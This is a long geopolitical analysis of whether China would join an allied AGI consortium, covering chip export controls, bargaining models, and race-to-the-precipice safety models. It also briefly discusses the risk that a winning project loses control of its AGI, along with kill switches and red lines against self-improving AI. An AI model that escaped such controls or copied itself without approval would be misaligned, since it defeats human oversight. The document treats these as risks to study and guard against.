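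WAICO gives China the rank of founder. Forethought wants the allies to invite China into a body they have designed, but China has already made the reverse offer. Its ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, called on the United States to join WAICO shortly before November's summit in Shenzhen, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*. Beijing has also invited the European Commission, according to a Brussels news site cited in Зеркало.az's *Китай предложил ЕС присоединиться к альянсу в сфере ИИ*. SESEC sees WAICO as the product of years of Chinese work on an alternative to existing rules, which suggests that China would be reluctant to accept rules written by others, as Forethought's plan requires.

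### Beijing's reply to the San Francisco Declaration

On 16 November, the day after the signing, a reporter asked Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning whether the declaration would affect the coming meeting between Xi and Trump. She replied that AI was the common wealth of humanity, that nobody should draw ideological lines or form closed and exclusive "small circles", and that all parties should work together on developing and governing AI, according to the Chinese text in Yicai's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理 不应当搞封闭排他小圈子* (2026). Her colleague Lin Jian had used almost the same wording in July and also objected to "technological blockade", according to the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 16, 2026* (2026).

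Inviting China would address its complaint about closed circles, but not its complaint about ideology if the founders still called themselves a coalition of democracies. Beijing's public statements also do not show what it would accept in private, because it gives up nothing by repeating a principle at a press conference.

The Chinese government reacted much more sharply to the American chip rule released the same day. The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* reports that the Commerce Ministry expressed "strong dissatisfaction and firm opposition" and threatened countermeasures. One week's statements are weak evidence, but they suggest that Beijing minds losing access to chips more than being left out of a declaration.

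### What China would gain by joining

Chips would be the main attraction. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but the embargo on advanced chips. The American decision to license H200s brought some temporary relief. Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump’s chip remarks* reports that Nvidia's interim chief executive told investors the company had stopped shipping its licensed chips of that generation to China by 17 November. The consortium's right to buy chips is worth more to Beijing now than while those shipments continued.

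Access to the consortium's models would matter less at first, since Chinese companies' own models trail by about seven months. Access would become valuable if the consortium got years ahead.

China's income from the project would depend almost entirely on how much equity it bought. Suppose, hypothetically, that the project earned $1 trillion a year. As a non-member in good standing, China would receive 0.9%, or $9 billion, which is about 0.05% of its national output. The largest stake it could buy, 23.9%, would bring in about $239 billion, a little over 1% of national output. Only the larger sum could influence China's decision to join, and to get it China would have to invest about $256 billion in a foreign-led project.

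Some of China's leading scientists would want a say in the safety rules. In March 2024 Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, joined Yoshua Bengio and other Western researchers in Beijing to call for red lines against AI systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval. As a junior member, China could not veto such rules, but its officials could see test results and argue their case before the founders voted. That access would matter only if China's political leaders shared the scientists' fears, and Yao and his colleagues do not speak for them.

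Finally, China might join because it feared being left out. If Xi's advisers shared Delaney's view that a lone leader would probably gain a decisive advantage, and thought China had lost the race, they might prefer a weak position inside the project to none at all. But if they thought China could still win, the same fear would push them to race, because the winner would gain so much.

### Why Beijing might refuse

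**Status.** Yan Xuetong, an international relations scholar at Tsinghua, wrote in Foreign Affairs in 2021 that Beijing believes its rise entitles it to a role in the world that is incompatible with unquestioned American dominance. An American majority vote would come close to the dominance he says Beijing rejects. Salib also warns that Beijing won't accept being permanently second. China did accept special burdens to enter the World Trade Organization in 2001, but its economy was then about an eighth the size of America's at market exchange rates, and it is now nearly two thirds the size.

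Concern for status can also favour joining. In *Social States* (2008), the Harvard political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston argues that China signed the nuclear test ban in 1996 partly to protect its image, even though the ban constrained its small arsenal more than the American one. Staying out would have isolated China from most of the world. A consortium with nine founders could not apply that pressure, especially while China was leading 37 other states in WAICO.

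**Regime security.** Chinese rules require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment has traced early AI regulations there to the Communist Party's concern with controlling information. Forethought's draft treaty defines beneficial AGI partly by its help in protecting individual rights, and includes a commitment not to use AI to persecute people at home. Beijing would expect other members to invoke that commitment over Xinjiang. Chinese officials could filter what the public saw of a foreign model and use it mainly in industry, but they could not rewrite the specification that governed it.

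Chips also raise this difficulty, but less of it. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained functions for tracking or remote shutdown. Chips designed to stop working without the members' permission would have the shutdown function that worried the regulator.

To prove that it had stopped frontier training, China would have to admit foreign inspectors to data centres that may also serve its army and police. It has accepted limited inspections before, including regular international visits to its chemical plants. But during negotiations on the nuclear test-ban treaty, it fought to make on-site inspections harder to start, and it has never ratified the treaty. Inspectors looking for hidden chips would need much wider access than those who visit declared factories.

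**American promises.** China's Commerce Ministry said November's chip rule ran counter to understandings between the two leaders. Outsiders can't check this, because neither side has published a full text. But the H200 episode is public, and it shows how little China can rely on a permission that Washington can withdraw within a year. Xi made the general point in 2018, when he told Chinese scientists that a country cannot obtain core technologies by asking, buying or begging. Mao repeated a version of it on 12 November, when she credited China's progress to its own innovation and to open cooperation, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ泡沫】中國外交部：美方應停止編造所謂間諜敘事、為科技封鎖尋找借口* (2026).

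### Leaving Taiwan out

If Taiwan were a founder and China joined later, Taiwan would outrank China. It would have part of the encryption key, access to the kill switch and a say in major decisions, all of which China would lack. No Chinese leader could accept that, which is why Forethought leaves Taiwan out of the founding group.

History supports this judgement. Before the UN gave Beijing China's seat in 1971, Beijing said through friendly governments that it would not join under any "two Chinas" formula, according to the German Marshall Fund's *The Distortion of UN Resolution 2758 and Limits on Taiwan’s Access*. It has been more flexible in economic bodies such as the World Trade Organization (WTO), where Taiwan can take part without claiming to be a state. But Taiwan had to join the WTO after China. Beijing would probably insist on the same order in the consortium, which would keep Taiwan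 out until China joined.

This would hurt the project from its first day, whether or not China ever joined. TSMC would make most of the project's chips, but Taiwan's government would have made no commitment to the project, either to put its orders first or to refuse customers that had lost good standing. Washington could compel some of this through its export rules, but the chip supply would then depend on the United States coercing a partner with no vote.

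The treaty would also serve Taiwan poorly. Until Taiwan became a member, it would have no right under the treaty to buy frontier chips, even those made on its own territory. Worse, a state keeps its good standing if it refrains from aggression against *member countries*, so under the current draft China could blockade Taiwan, cut off the project's main supplier and still qualify for benefits. The promise not to use AI to violate national sovereignty wouldn't resolve this, because Beijing regards Taiwan as Chinese territory and would read the promise as protecting its own claim.

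The founders could fix part of this without making Taiwan a member. The draft lets companies worth more than $1 trillion buy non-voting equity, and TSMC passed that value in 2025. A stake would give TSMC a reason to favour the project, though it would not bind the government that licenses its exports. The treaty could also treat any interference with chip deliveries to the project as a breach, wherever it happened, which would cover a blockade without naming Taiwan. Beijing would see the purpose, but it might find such a rule easier to accept than one that recognised Taipei.

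The less likely Chinese membership is, the stronger Belfield's case for making Taiwan a partner from the start becomes.

### A simple model of joining or racing

A calculation with invented numbers helps show how these considerations combine. The numbers stand for values and chances as Beijing sees them. Suppose that being first to AGI is worth 100 to China, junior membership is worth 20 if the founders keep their promises, and exclusion, which is what China gets if they break them, is worth 0. Racing has a 15% chance of success, and the effort of racing subtracts 5, so racing is worth 0.15 × 100 − 5 = 10.

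If Beijing puts the chance that the founders keep their promises at *q*, joining is worth 20*q*. That exceeds 10 only if *q* is above 50%. More generally, China should join when

*qM* > 100*p* − *c*,

where *M* is the value of membership, *p* the chance that racing succeeds and *c* its cost. The table shows how much trust China would need at different chances of success.

| Chance that racing succeeds | Value of racing | Trust needed if membership is worth 20 | Trust needed if membership is worth 40 |
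|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | Any chance at all | Any chance at all |
| 10% | 5 | More than 25% | More than 12.5% |
| 15% | 10 | More than 50% | More than 25% |
| 20% | 15 | More than 75% | More than 37.5% |
| 25% | 20 | Joining never wins | More than 50% |

Suppose membership is worth 20 to Beijing. If Beijing puts its chance of catching up at 25%, joining is only as good as racing if it has complete trust. Small changes in that estimate matter a great deal, because each extra percentage point raises the trust Beijing needs by five points.

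The assumption that most favours joining is that second place is worth nothing. Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries have gained most from general-purpose technologies by spreading them through the whole economy, and less by inventing them first. If he is right about AI, a China that lost the race by seven months could still do well. If a close second place is worth 10, racing is worth 18.5, and China would need to be more than 92.5% sure the promises would be kept for joining to be the better choice. If second place is worth 12 or more, joining is never better than racing, even if China is certain the promises would be kept.

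Beijing would need less trust to join if it thought racing was dangerous. If it believed that racing added five percentage points to the chance of a disaster as bad as victory is good (−100), racing would be worth only 5, and 25% trust would be enough. Tegmark's warning that the winner would lose control of its AGI could therefore do more to bring China in than a larger share of the profits.

The model also leaves out the use of force and cheating. China might join, collect the benefits and secretly continue a small frontier programme. Weak inspection makes membership more attractive to Beijing but less useful to everyone else, so a quick Chinese acceptance would not by itself be good news for the founders.

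### What evidence would change the numbers

China's chance of success depends mainly on chips. Outsiders can watch Huawei's output, the supply of Chinese high-bandwidth memory, and whether a Chinese factory starts using a Chinese-made extreme ultraviolet machine in production. The chance would also seem to be rising if the lag of Chinese AI models shrank below four months, and falling if it grew well past 14. But the number used in the model is Beijing's own estimate of that chance, which may be higher than an outsider's because the officials and companies who report to Xi want funding for their programmes and so have a reason to overstate their progress.

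The burden of racing would show in China's budgets and in what it gave up, such as chips its ordinary businesses could have used. The best evidence of the value of membership would be how the founders treated one another. If Japan and South Korea got their chips and models on time, a later member could expect some benefit too. Another order like the one that cut allies off from Fable 5 would lower the value of membership for everyone except the United States.

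Trust is the hardest number to observe, but some tests of it are coming soon. The trade truce between the two countries expires in January 2027. They have also discussed an emergency mechanism for AI incidents, which was not yet working in mid-November, according to VOA. Keeping small promises like these would not prove that the founders would share AGI, because they would be far more tempted to break that promise. Breaking the small ones would be much stronger evidence that they would not share it.

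Chinese leaders' statements about AGI would help to estimate the remaining values. The government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 focuses on using AI across the economy. If Beijing thinks of AI in those terms, it would value first place at less than 100 and second place at much more than 0. It would then have little reason to put winning the race above everything else, and even less reason to accept a foreign limit on training.

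### Which concessions would matter most

The same model can compare concessions, starting from the case where China needs more than 50% trust.

| Change to the terms or to how Beijing sees them | Trust needed |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| The founders promise 30 instead of 20 | 33% |
| The founders still offer 20, but hand over 5 at the start for China to keep | 33% |
| Junior rank costs the Chinese government 5 at home, whatever the founders do | 75% |
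| A broken promise leaves China at −10, because it has dismantled its own programme | 67% |

Handing over a quarter of the benefits at the start has the same effect as increasing the total promised benefits by 50%. Early payment is therefore the cheapest concession, provided the founders pay in cash rather than chips.

Rank matters almost as much. If the harm to the Chinese leadership at home from being a junior member were 10, joining would never be its best option, however reliable the founders were. The founders could reduce that harm with little money. They could agree now that their special rights would end with the interim treaty. They could let Chinese inspectors visit American sites whenever American inspectors visited Chinese ones. They could also make any change to the training limit a major decision and put a little more equity on sale, so that China and a few partners could block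 such a change. Congress might find these concessions harder to approve than a payment.

Letting China pause its frontier programme without dismantling it, as Justen suggests, would remove the extra loss in the last row.

Even with these changes, Beijing might prefer good standing to membership. Either status would require it to stop frontier training and admit inspectors, but with good standing it would not have to make a large investment or accept a junior seat under an American majority. A government that cared a great deal about rank could take good standing, describe it as an agreement between equals, and remain the leading member of WAICO.

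## Whether exclusion makes China race harder

Keeping chips from China could make it try harder, achieve less, or both. The four-step plan works only if China achieves less, because a country that kept pace would have little reason to accept the founders' terms. But if China also tried harder, it would become less dependent on the chips the founders were offering and might take more risks to catch up. Evidence since October 2022, when the main American controls began, points to both effects. Most of the visible extra effort has gone into making chips, with much less sign of a rush towards AGI.

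### What the Chinese government has done

In May 2024 China's main state chip fund raised a third round of 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), slightly more than its first two rounds combined. Chipmakers that build new factories must also show that at least half of their equipment comes from Chinese suppliers, and Beijing eventually wants that share to reach 100%, according to The Decoder's *Despite Trump's approval, China slows Nvidia chip imports to protect domestic industry*.

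Extreme ultraviolet lithography is the hardest part to replace. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had built a prototype machine that could generate extreme ultraviolet light but had not made a working chip. The government wanted the machine to produce chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

Beijing has also discouraged companies from buying the American chips they were allowed to have. In August 2025 regulators told them to halt new Nvidia orders, according to Asia Financial's *Nvidia’s Biggest Chinese Buyer Can No Longer Use Its Chips For AI*. The government later barred foreign AI chips from new state-funded data centres. Thubron reports in *China bans Nvidia, AMD, and Intel AI chips from state-funded data centers* that builders of sites less than 30% complete had to remove any they had already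 installed.

When President Trump approved H200 sales in December 2025, Chinese officials told companies to pause their purchases. They considered a quota requiring H200 buyers to also buy Chinese chips, The Decoder reports. H200 purchases were still blocked in May 2026, when customs officers began stopping an Nvidia gaming chip that AI developers had been using as a substitute, according to Antena 3's *Beijingul a interzis un cip Nvidia în plină vizită*.

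Beijing then allowed some orders. EconoTimes' *China Seeks to Push Out Nvidia but Still Needs U.S. AI Chips* (2026), a summary of a Heritage Foundation commentary, says that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and the internet company Tencent had each bought about 10,000 H200s by August. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in its third quarter before shipments stopped, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). If these were all H200s at about $30,000 each, China got about 80,000 of them. Together they would have less than a tenth of the computing power that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce this year.

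If Beijing cared only about reaching AGI first, it would have taken every chip on offer instead of banning Nvidia's. Howard Yu, a business professor in Switzerland, thinks Beijing decided that relying on American technology was riskier than building its own. Ngày Nay's *Đằng sau lệnh cấm chip Nvidia của Trung Quốc* summarises his commentary, in which he warned that losing Nvidia chips could delay advanced AI features on Chinese platforms by 18 to 24 months. Beijing probably also wanted to protect Huawei's sales. But the New York Times reported that China's Ministry of State Security had helped companies smuggle advanced chips for at least two years, so the government may have wanted the leading laboratories to have Nvidia chips and everyone else to buy Chinese ones.

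Many of these restrictions came while Washington was loosening its own. This is a problem for the consortium's founders, who would offer chips in return for cooperation. Chinese officials might accept the chips and keep building up their own industry in case the offer ended.

### What Chinese chipmakers have achieved

In September 2026 Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said the company could not make enough AI chips to meet demand in China and so had no plan for full-scale sales abroad. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* attributes much of the shortage to SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, which has failed to expand its advanced production fast enough.

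Part of SMIC's problem is yield, the share of chips that work, which is lower because the company has no extreme ultraviolet machines. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that the yield on Huawei's latest AI processors had risen to nearly 40%, from 20% a year earlier. That figure is almost two years old, so yields may well be higher now.

Huawei's chips are more than three years behind Nvidia's. Huawei's next training chip, due in early 2027, should perform about 2×10¹⁵ operations a second in a low-precision format, about the same as the H200, which Nvidia released in late 2023. Tom's Hardware lists the H200 at twice that speed, but Nvidia's figure assumes a shortcut that skips some of the calculations. Huawei expects its 2029 chip to be about 40% as fast as the one Nvidia planned to release at the end of 2026.

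Memory is also scarce. Since the United States restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory in December 2024, Chinese chipmakers have bought more of it on the grey market, usually at several times the price foreign buyers pay. The Standard's *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* reports that Huawei was asking more than 250,000 yuan (about $35,000) in September for its most advanced AI card, 20% to 50% more than two months earlier. The Financial Times expected Huawei's AI chip sales to grow by at least 60% this year, but some of that growth comes from higher prices, so sales figures are a poor guide to output.

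Critics of export controls say the controls backfire by creating Chinese competitors. *China’s Z.ai and America’s Self-Defeating AI Strategy*, an August 2025 opinion article in the Hindustan Times, claimed that Huawei was quickly filling the gap left by the controls and that China was shipping chips abroad years ahead of schedule. A year later, Huawei could not meet demand within China. The critics may still be right about the longer term, since the shortage gives Chinese chipmakers guaranteed customers and high prices.

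### What limits Chinese AI companies

For some time, the chip shortage did less harm to training than to serving customers. When Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, it apologised for how slowly the model ran. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* suggests that Chinese developers publish their weights partly because foreign companies with enough chips can then run the models for them.

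November's American rule on renting chips abroad affects training more directly. Moonshot prefers to rent from overseas providers. A person familiar with the company told Reuters that if Moonshot lost them all, it would expect at least a year between major releases instead of six months, and that data centres in China could not make up for the loss (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times). Zhipu, another leading developer, is late with a model of about 3 trillion parameters (adjustable numbers, including its weights), and the rule could delay it into 2027.

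Chips are one cause of these delays. Another is that American companies have become better at stopping rivals from training on their models' answers, which a source told Reuters had already slowed Zhipu before the rule took effect. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects such measures to affect updates to existing models first, and the loss of foreign computing power to affect the next generation, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

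The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that American chips provide about two thirds of the AI computing power available to China. Legal purchases make up 18% of the total, smuggling 22% and rented foreign data centres 23%. If the new rule ended all renting and nothing replaced it, China would lose almost a quarter of its computing power. If Washington also stopped the smuggling, the loss would be 45%. Companies that train abroad, such as Moonshot and Alibaba, would lose a much larger share than those with chips at home.

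The rule has increased spending on Chinese chips and reduced planned spending on AI as a whole. Tencent may move up to half of its 2027 budget for Nvidia chips and services to Chinese suppliers, and Alibaba and ByteDance are making similar changes. But The Straits Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* reports that Chinese suppliers cannot meet the demand. Total AI investment by Chinese cloud companies will probably grow more slowly, and Tencent's overall spending may fall. A company that wants to race harder may still spend less because there are too few chips to buy.

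Chan expects the gap with the best American models to widen in the near term, while Chinese companies become less vulnerable to foreign restrictions. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology, told VOA that 2027 would be critical in showing whether Huawei's systems can work reliably through a long training run. The controls therefore give the consortium time, but they probably become less effective as China replaces what it cannot import.

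### What studies of firms and patents can show

Economists have mostly studied the Entity List, the Commerce Department's blacklist of foreign companies. Because the department adds companies at different times, researchers can compare a newly listed company with similar unlisted ones.

*Technological Decoupling?* (2024), a World Bank working paper by Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, used this approach and found that American restrictions reduced the number and quality of Chinese companies' patents, mainly because they did less research with American inventors. *Mapping U.S.-China Technology Decoupling*, by Han, Jiang and Mei, looked at whole fields of technology, using patent citations to measure how far the two countries' research had separated. It found that greater separation was associated with more Chinese patents but lower productivity and market value for Chinese firms. This fits the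 idea that China tries harder and achieves less, but patent counts are an uncertain measure of effort or achievement because Chinese authorities have long subsidised patents, so companies may file more of them without inventing more.

Crosignani, Han and colleagues studied the effects on American suppliers in *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024). When Washington restricted sales to a Chinese company, shares in that company's American suppliers fell by about 2.5% relative to the market, a combined loss of around $130 billion. The suppliers also became more likely to drop Chinese customers that were not restricted, so the restrictions affected companies that researchers might otherwise use for comparison.

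Suppose, with invented numbers, that listed companies raise their research spending by 15% after a new control and unlisted ones by 10%. A study comparing the two groups would put the effect of listing at 5 percentage points. But if the unlisted companies also raised their spending because they feared being listed next, and spending in both groups would otherwise have grown by only 4%, the true effect on the listed companies would be 11 points.

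The problem is worse for the October 2022 controls because they covered all of China at once, and other countries differ from China in too many ways to show what it would have done without them. Researchers can estimate the effect of listing by comparing listed companies with unlisted ones, but they have no similar way to estimate how much of China's national effort is due to the controls.

### How competition reduces safety

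*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a different danger, in which competitors take fewer precautions to finish first. Each team has a fixed capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the AI. Its project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster for everyone.

A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, where *e* is enmity. A team does not mind who wins when enmity is 0, but considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when enmity is 1.

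Suppose both teams know that the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the other team can overtake it by choosing slightly less than *s* − Δ, which makes winning worth almost *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*). It therefore overtakes unless

*s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, the highest it can choose without losing, and has a 70% chance of causing a disaster. If enmity falls to 0.5, the safety level rises to 0.6. If the lead is at least as large as the enmity, the leader can be completely safe without losing.

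The table shows the chance of a disaster when each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2, calculated with the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0% | 36% | 39% |
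| 4 | 1 | 50% | 60% | 61% |

More information can make the race more dangerous because teams learn when a risk is worth taking. If nobody knows who is ahead, cutting safety only slightly raises a team's chance of winning. If everyone knows that two teams are close, both have a strong reason to cut safety. When each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams take the most risks, but they rarely win. In the model, complete ignorance is never more dangerous than private or public knowledge, but private knowledge is not always safer than public knowledge.

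In this model, a consortium would help by merging teams and increasing the lead, but could do harm by increasing enmity. If a merger reduced four teams to two but doubled their enmity from 0.5 to 1, the chance of disaster with full information would rise slightly, from 39% to 42%. The lead needed for complete safety would also double.

The model treats capabilities as fixed, so an excluded team cannot respond by investing more, as China has done in chips. It also assumes that a team far enough behind will calmly give up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that people who were behind in a simple race game were more inclined to choose unsafe development, and that players also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. A government with expert advisers may behave differently from a participant in an experiment, but the result is a reason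 to doubt that a larger lead always makes the other side more careful.

The model also leaves out agreements, which need information to work, so it doesn't show that rivals should hide their progress from each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models companies that agree to slow down. It finds that a company has more reason to cheat when its rival takes longer to respond, because it can build a larger lead in the meantime. Telling Beijing about training runs, as Belfield suggests, could therefore make a deal easier to keep, even though it could make an unrestrained race more dangerous.

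### "The Manhattan Trap" and whether China would race anyway

Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that the reasons for racing to superintelligence are also reasons not to race. Supporters of a race assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, even over a country with nuclear weapons, and that governments understand this. But if Beijing understood this, it would see an American or allied project as a threat to its survival and might use force to stop the project.

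The same assumption makes a loss of control more serious. An AI that could defeat a great power's army would also be a mortal threat to the country that built it. Katzke and Futerman think a decisive advantage would require AI to improve extremely fast, which is when control would be hardest. Even if the project kept control, the few people in charge would have enough power to end democracy at home.

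They conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back if the other did too. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 10 to each country, racing alone 7, a race between both 3, and holding back alone 0. A country then does better by holding back if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same. If racing alone were worth 15, a country would do better by racing, however much it trusted the other. This would be a prisoner's dilemma, and an agreement would have to punish cheating as well as build trust. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

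Katzke and Futerman expect that inspectors could check such an agreement, because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI. This is the weakest part of their case, because today's frontier companies train their most powerful models in the same kinds of data centres that serve ordinary customers, and sell access to many of those models. Their argument also depends on the decisive advantage. They acknowledge that a rival could keep up if AI made countries stronger only gradually. Holding back would then look much less attractive than racing.

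Their opponents reply that a race is inevitable, so American restraint would only help China win. Chinese policy supports part of this reply, because the drive for independence in chips began well before the main controls of 2022. The state chip fund dates from 2014. In 2015 the Made in China 2025 programme set a target of 70% self-sufficiency in core components and materials, and in 2017 the government announced that it wanted China to lead the world in AI by 2030.

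However, American restrictions also began before October 2022. In 2015 Washington stopped Intel from supplying processors to several Chinese supercomputing centres. It cut off the telecoms company ZTE in 2018 and restricted sales to Huawei in 2019, the year of the chip fund's second round. The lithography prototype took six years, according to the Reuters report, so work on it would also have begun around 2019. By then, the Dutch government had held up the first shipment of an extreme ultraviolet machine to China, so the project may have been partly a response to restrictions.

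The state fund's growth gives a rough idea of how much changed. The second round was 47% larger than the first. If the third had grown at the same rate, it would have reached about 300 billion yuan. The actual sum was 15% higher. Two earlier rounds are far too few to establish a trend, but they show that state funding could have increased greatly without the controls.

Private companies changed their behaviour more. Before the controls, the government subsidised a domestic chip industry, but that industry's best potential customers bought from Nvidia. According to Thubron, Nvidia at one point made 20% to 25% of its data-centre revenue in China. The controls and Beijing's orders in response gave Huawei the customers that subsidies alone had not.

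None of these plans was a crash programme to build AGI. The 2017 plan set targets for the size of the AI industry, and "AI Plus" in 2025 was about using AI throughout the economy. The record therefore suggests that China would have sought its own chips and a leading AI industry anyway, but it doesn't show that China would have raced for superintelligence. An allied consortium that openly set out to build AGI first might itself persuade Beijing to try.

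### Rare-earth retaliation and the allies

China has also responded to export controls with its own. In 2023 it began to require licences for exports of gallium and germanium, metals used in some specialised chips and in infrared optics. China supplied 99% of the world's gallium in 2024, according to *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S* (Tom's Hardware). In December 2024, after the United States tightened its chip controls again, China banned exports of both metals to American buyers.

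China went further in 2025 with rare earths, a group of metals used in powerful magnets and other products. It introduced licensing rules for seven of them in April after President Trump's tariffs, so those rules were not mainly a response to chip controls. The rules it announced in October were much broader. A company anywhere in the world would have needed Beijing's permission to export a product if the covered Chinese materials made up more than 0.1% of it, according to Antena 3's *China suspendă mai multe restricții în exportul de pământuri rare*.

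This gave Japanese and European companies the same problem as American ones. Pax Silica began two months later, and the shared problem probably made it more attractive because one of its aims was to reduce such dependence. The threat also won a concession from Washington. Clark Hill's *China Hits "Pause" On Rare-Earth Export Controls* (2025) explains that China suspended the October rules after the United States agreed to postpone its restrictions on subsidiaries of blacklisted companies.

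The April licences remain in force, so Beijing can still approve shipments to one ally and delay them to another. The Netherlands has already experienced this kind of pressure. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips. China blocked exports from the company's Chinese plant, and European carmakers warned of shortages. The Dutch government suspended its control order in November, after China began to allow some deliveries. After so much trouble over cheap car chips, a Dutch government would hesitate to stop servicing China's lithography machines.

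Over several years, though, retaliation also encourages its targets to find substitutes. *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains* (Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues, 2025) found that after China tightened its rare-earth restrictions in 2010, innovation and exports outside China rose in the industries that depended most on rare earths. The study could compare industries that used rare earths heavily with industries that used little, so it offers better evidence of how targets respond to restrictions than any available for the chip controls. It suggests that Chinese retaliation and American controls both lose force over time.

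The next test will come soon, when China's suspensions of two export restrictions expire. The suspension of the October rules runs until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, the day the trade truce ends. The suspension of the ban on gallium and germanium sales to the United States lasts until 27 January, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

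### Telling extra racing from racing that would have happened anyway

China's total spending reveals little about why it is racing. Its timing, its purpose and the companies involved would be more useful evidence.

| What to watch | If exclusion is the cause | If China would have raced anyway |
|---|---|---|
| When spending rises | Soon after a new control | According to existing five-year plans |
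| What the money buys | Mainly what the controls cover, such as memory and lithography | Also researchers, electricity and data, which China can get without the allies |
| Who changes course | Mostly the companies that lost access | Most companies, to a similar extent |
| What happens when controls ease | Spending falls back | Spending continues |

The last comparison is the least reliable. When Washington allowed H20 and H200 sales, Beijing kept promoting Chinese chips. That could mean the controls had never mattered much, or that they had destroyed Beijing's trust in American supplies.

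None of these signs would show whether China was racing for AGI or only for independence in chips. A race for AGI would probably involve putting scarce chips into one or two very large training runs, even if ordinary businesses went without. Chinese developers might also stop publishing their best models' weights and spend less time on safety tests. Chinese companies still publish the weights of many of their strongest models, which would make little sense in an all-out race.

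November's rule allows a better comparison than the 2022 controls, because some companies depend on foreign data centres far more than others. Moonshot and Alibaba rely heavily on them, while DeepSeek and Zhipu have worked with Huawei to use its chips. If Moonshot and Alibaba increase their spending on Chinese chips and engineers much more than DeepSeek and Zhipu do in 2027, the rule is a likely cause. The difference would probably understate the rule's effect, because the extra orders would also raise prices and waiting times for DeepSeek and Zhipu.

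## Whether an excluded power would strike first

China could try to stop the consortium's project by force instead of joining or racing it. It would be most tempted to do so if it could neither catch up nor trust the founders' offer. Effective chip controls would stop it from catching up, and the founders cannot easily make their offer believable.

Strategists call such an attack preventive, because its purpose is to keep a rival from growing stronger. In a pre-emptive attack, by contrast, a state moves first because it expects the enemy to strike within days.

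### From spying to missile strikes

China's options range from reading the project's email to bombing its data centres. The judgements in the table are rough, because no government appears to have admitted attacking another country's frontier AI project.

| Action | Purpose | Chance of a long delay | Risk of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage | To learn how far the project has got, or to copy its work | None by itself, though theft could close the gap | Low, because states tolerate spying |
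| Covert sabotage | To spoil work without leaving proof of who did it | Low, because developers can return to a saved version | Low unless the victim finds proof |
| Open cyberattack | To disrupt the project and send a warning | Low to moderate | Moderate |
| Blockade | To keep new chips from the project | Moderate, and only while it lasts | High |
| Missile strikes | To destroy data centres or chip factories | High for one site, lower for a network of sites | Very high |

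*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists nuclear precedents for sabotage. The Allies sabotaged Nazi Germany's nuclear work, the United States and Israel carried out cyberattacks on Iran's programme, and the United States did the same to North Korea's. Germany was already at war with the Allies. The cyberattacks did not start a war by themselves, but Iran and North Korea continued their programmes, and North Korea now has nuclear weapons.

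If China imposed a blockade, it would probably target Taiwan, whose factories would make most of the project's chips. China could cut off new supplies this way without attacking a data centre on American soil. But the consortium would keep the chips it already had, so a blockade that began just before AGI would come too late. A blockade would also disrupt much of China's own trade, and governments generally treat one as an act of war.

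### Why a declining power might attack

Powell's version of Fearon's theory compares what a declining state would lose by waiting with what its rival could give it immediately and the losses a war would cause.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state could secure a position worth 60 by fighting now, before subtracting its losses from the war. If it waits, its rival will grow stronger and will have no reason to leave it more than 20. The rival can also hand over benefits worth 25 today, so waiting is worth 45. If those losses would be 10, fighting is worth 50 and the state attacks. If they would be 20, fighting is worth only 40 and the state takes the deal.

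In the consortium's case, the theory predicts that Beijing would attack only if it expected to lose a lot of power quickly, believed an attack would work only for a limited time, and saw no credible promise that the founders would hold back once they were ahead. If AI strengthened countries only gradually, the expected loss in any one year would be too small to justify a war with the United States.

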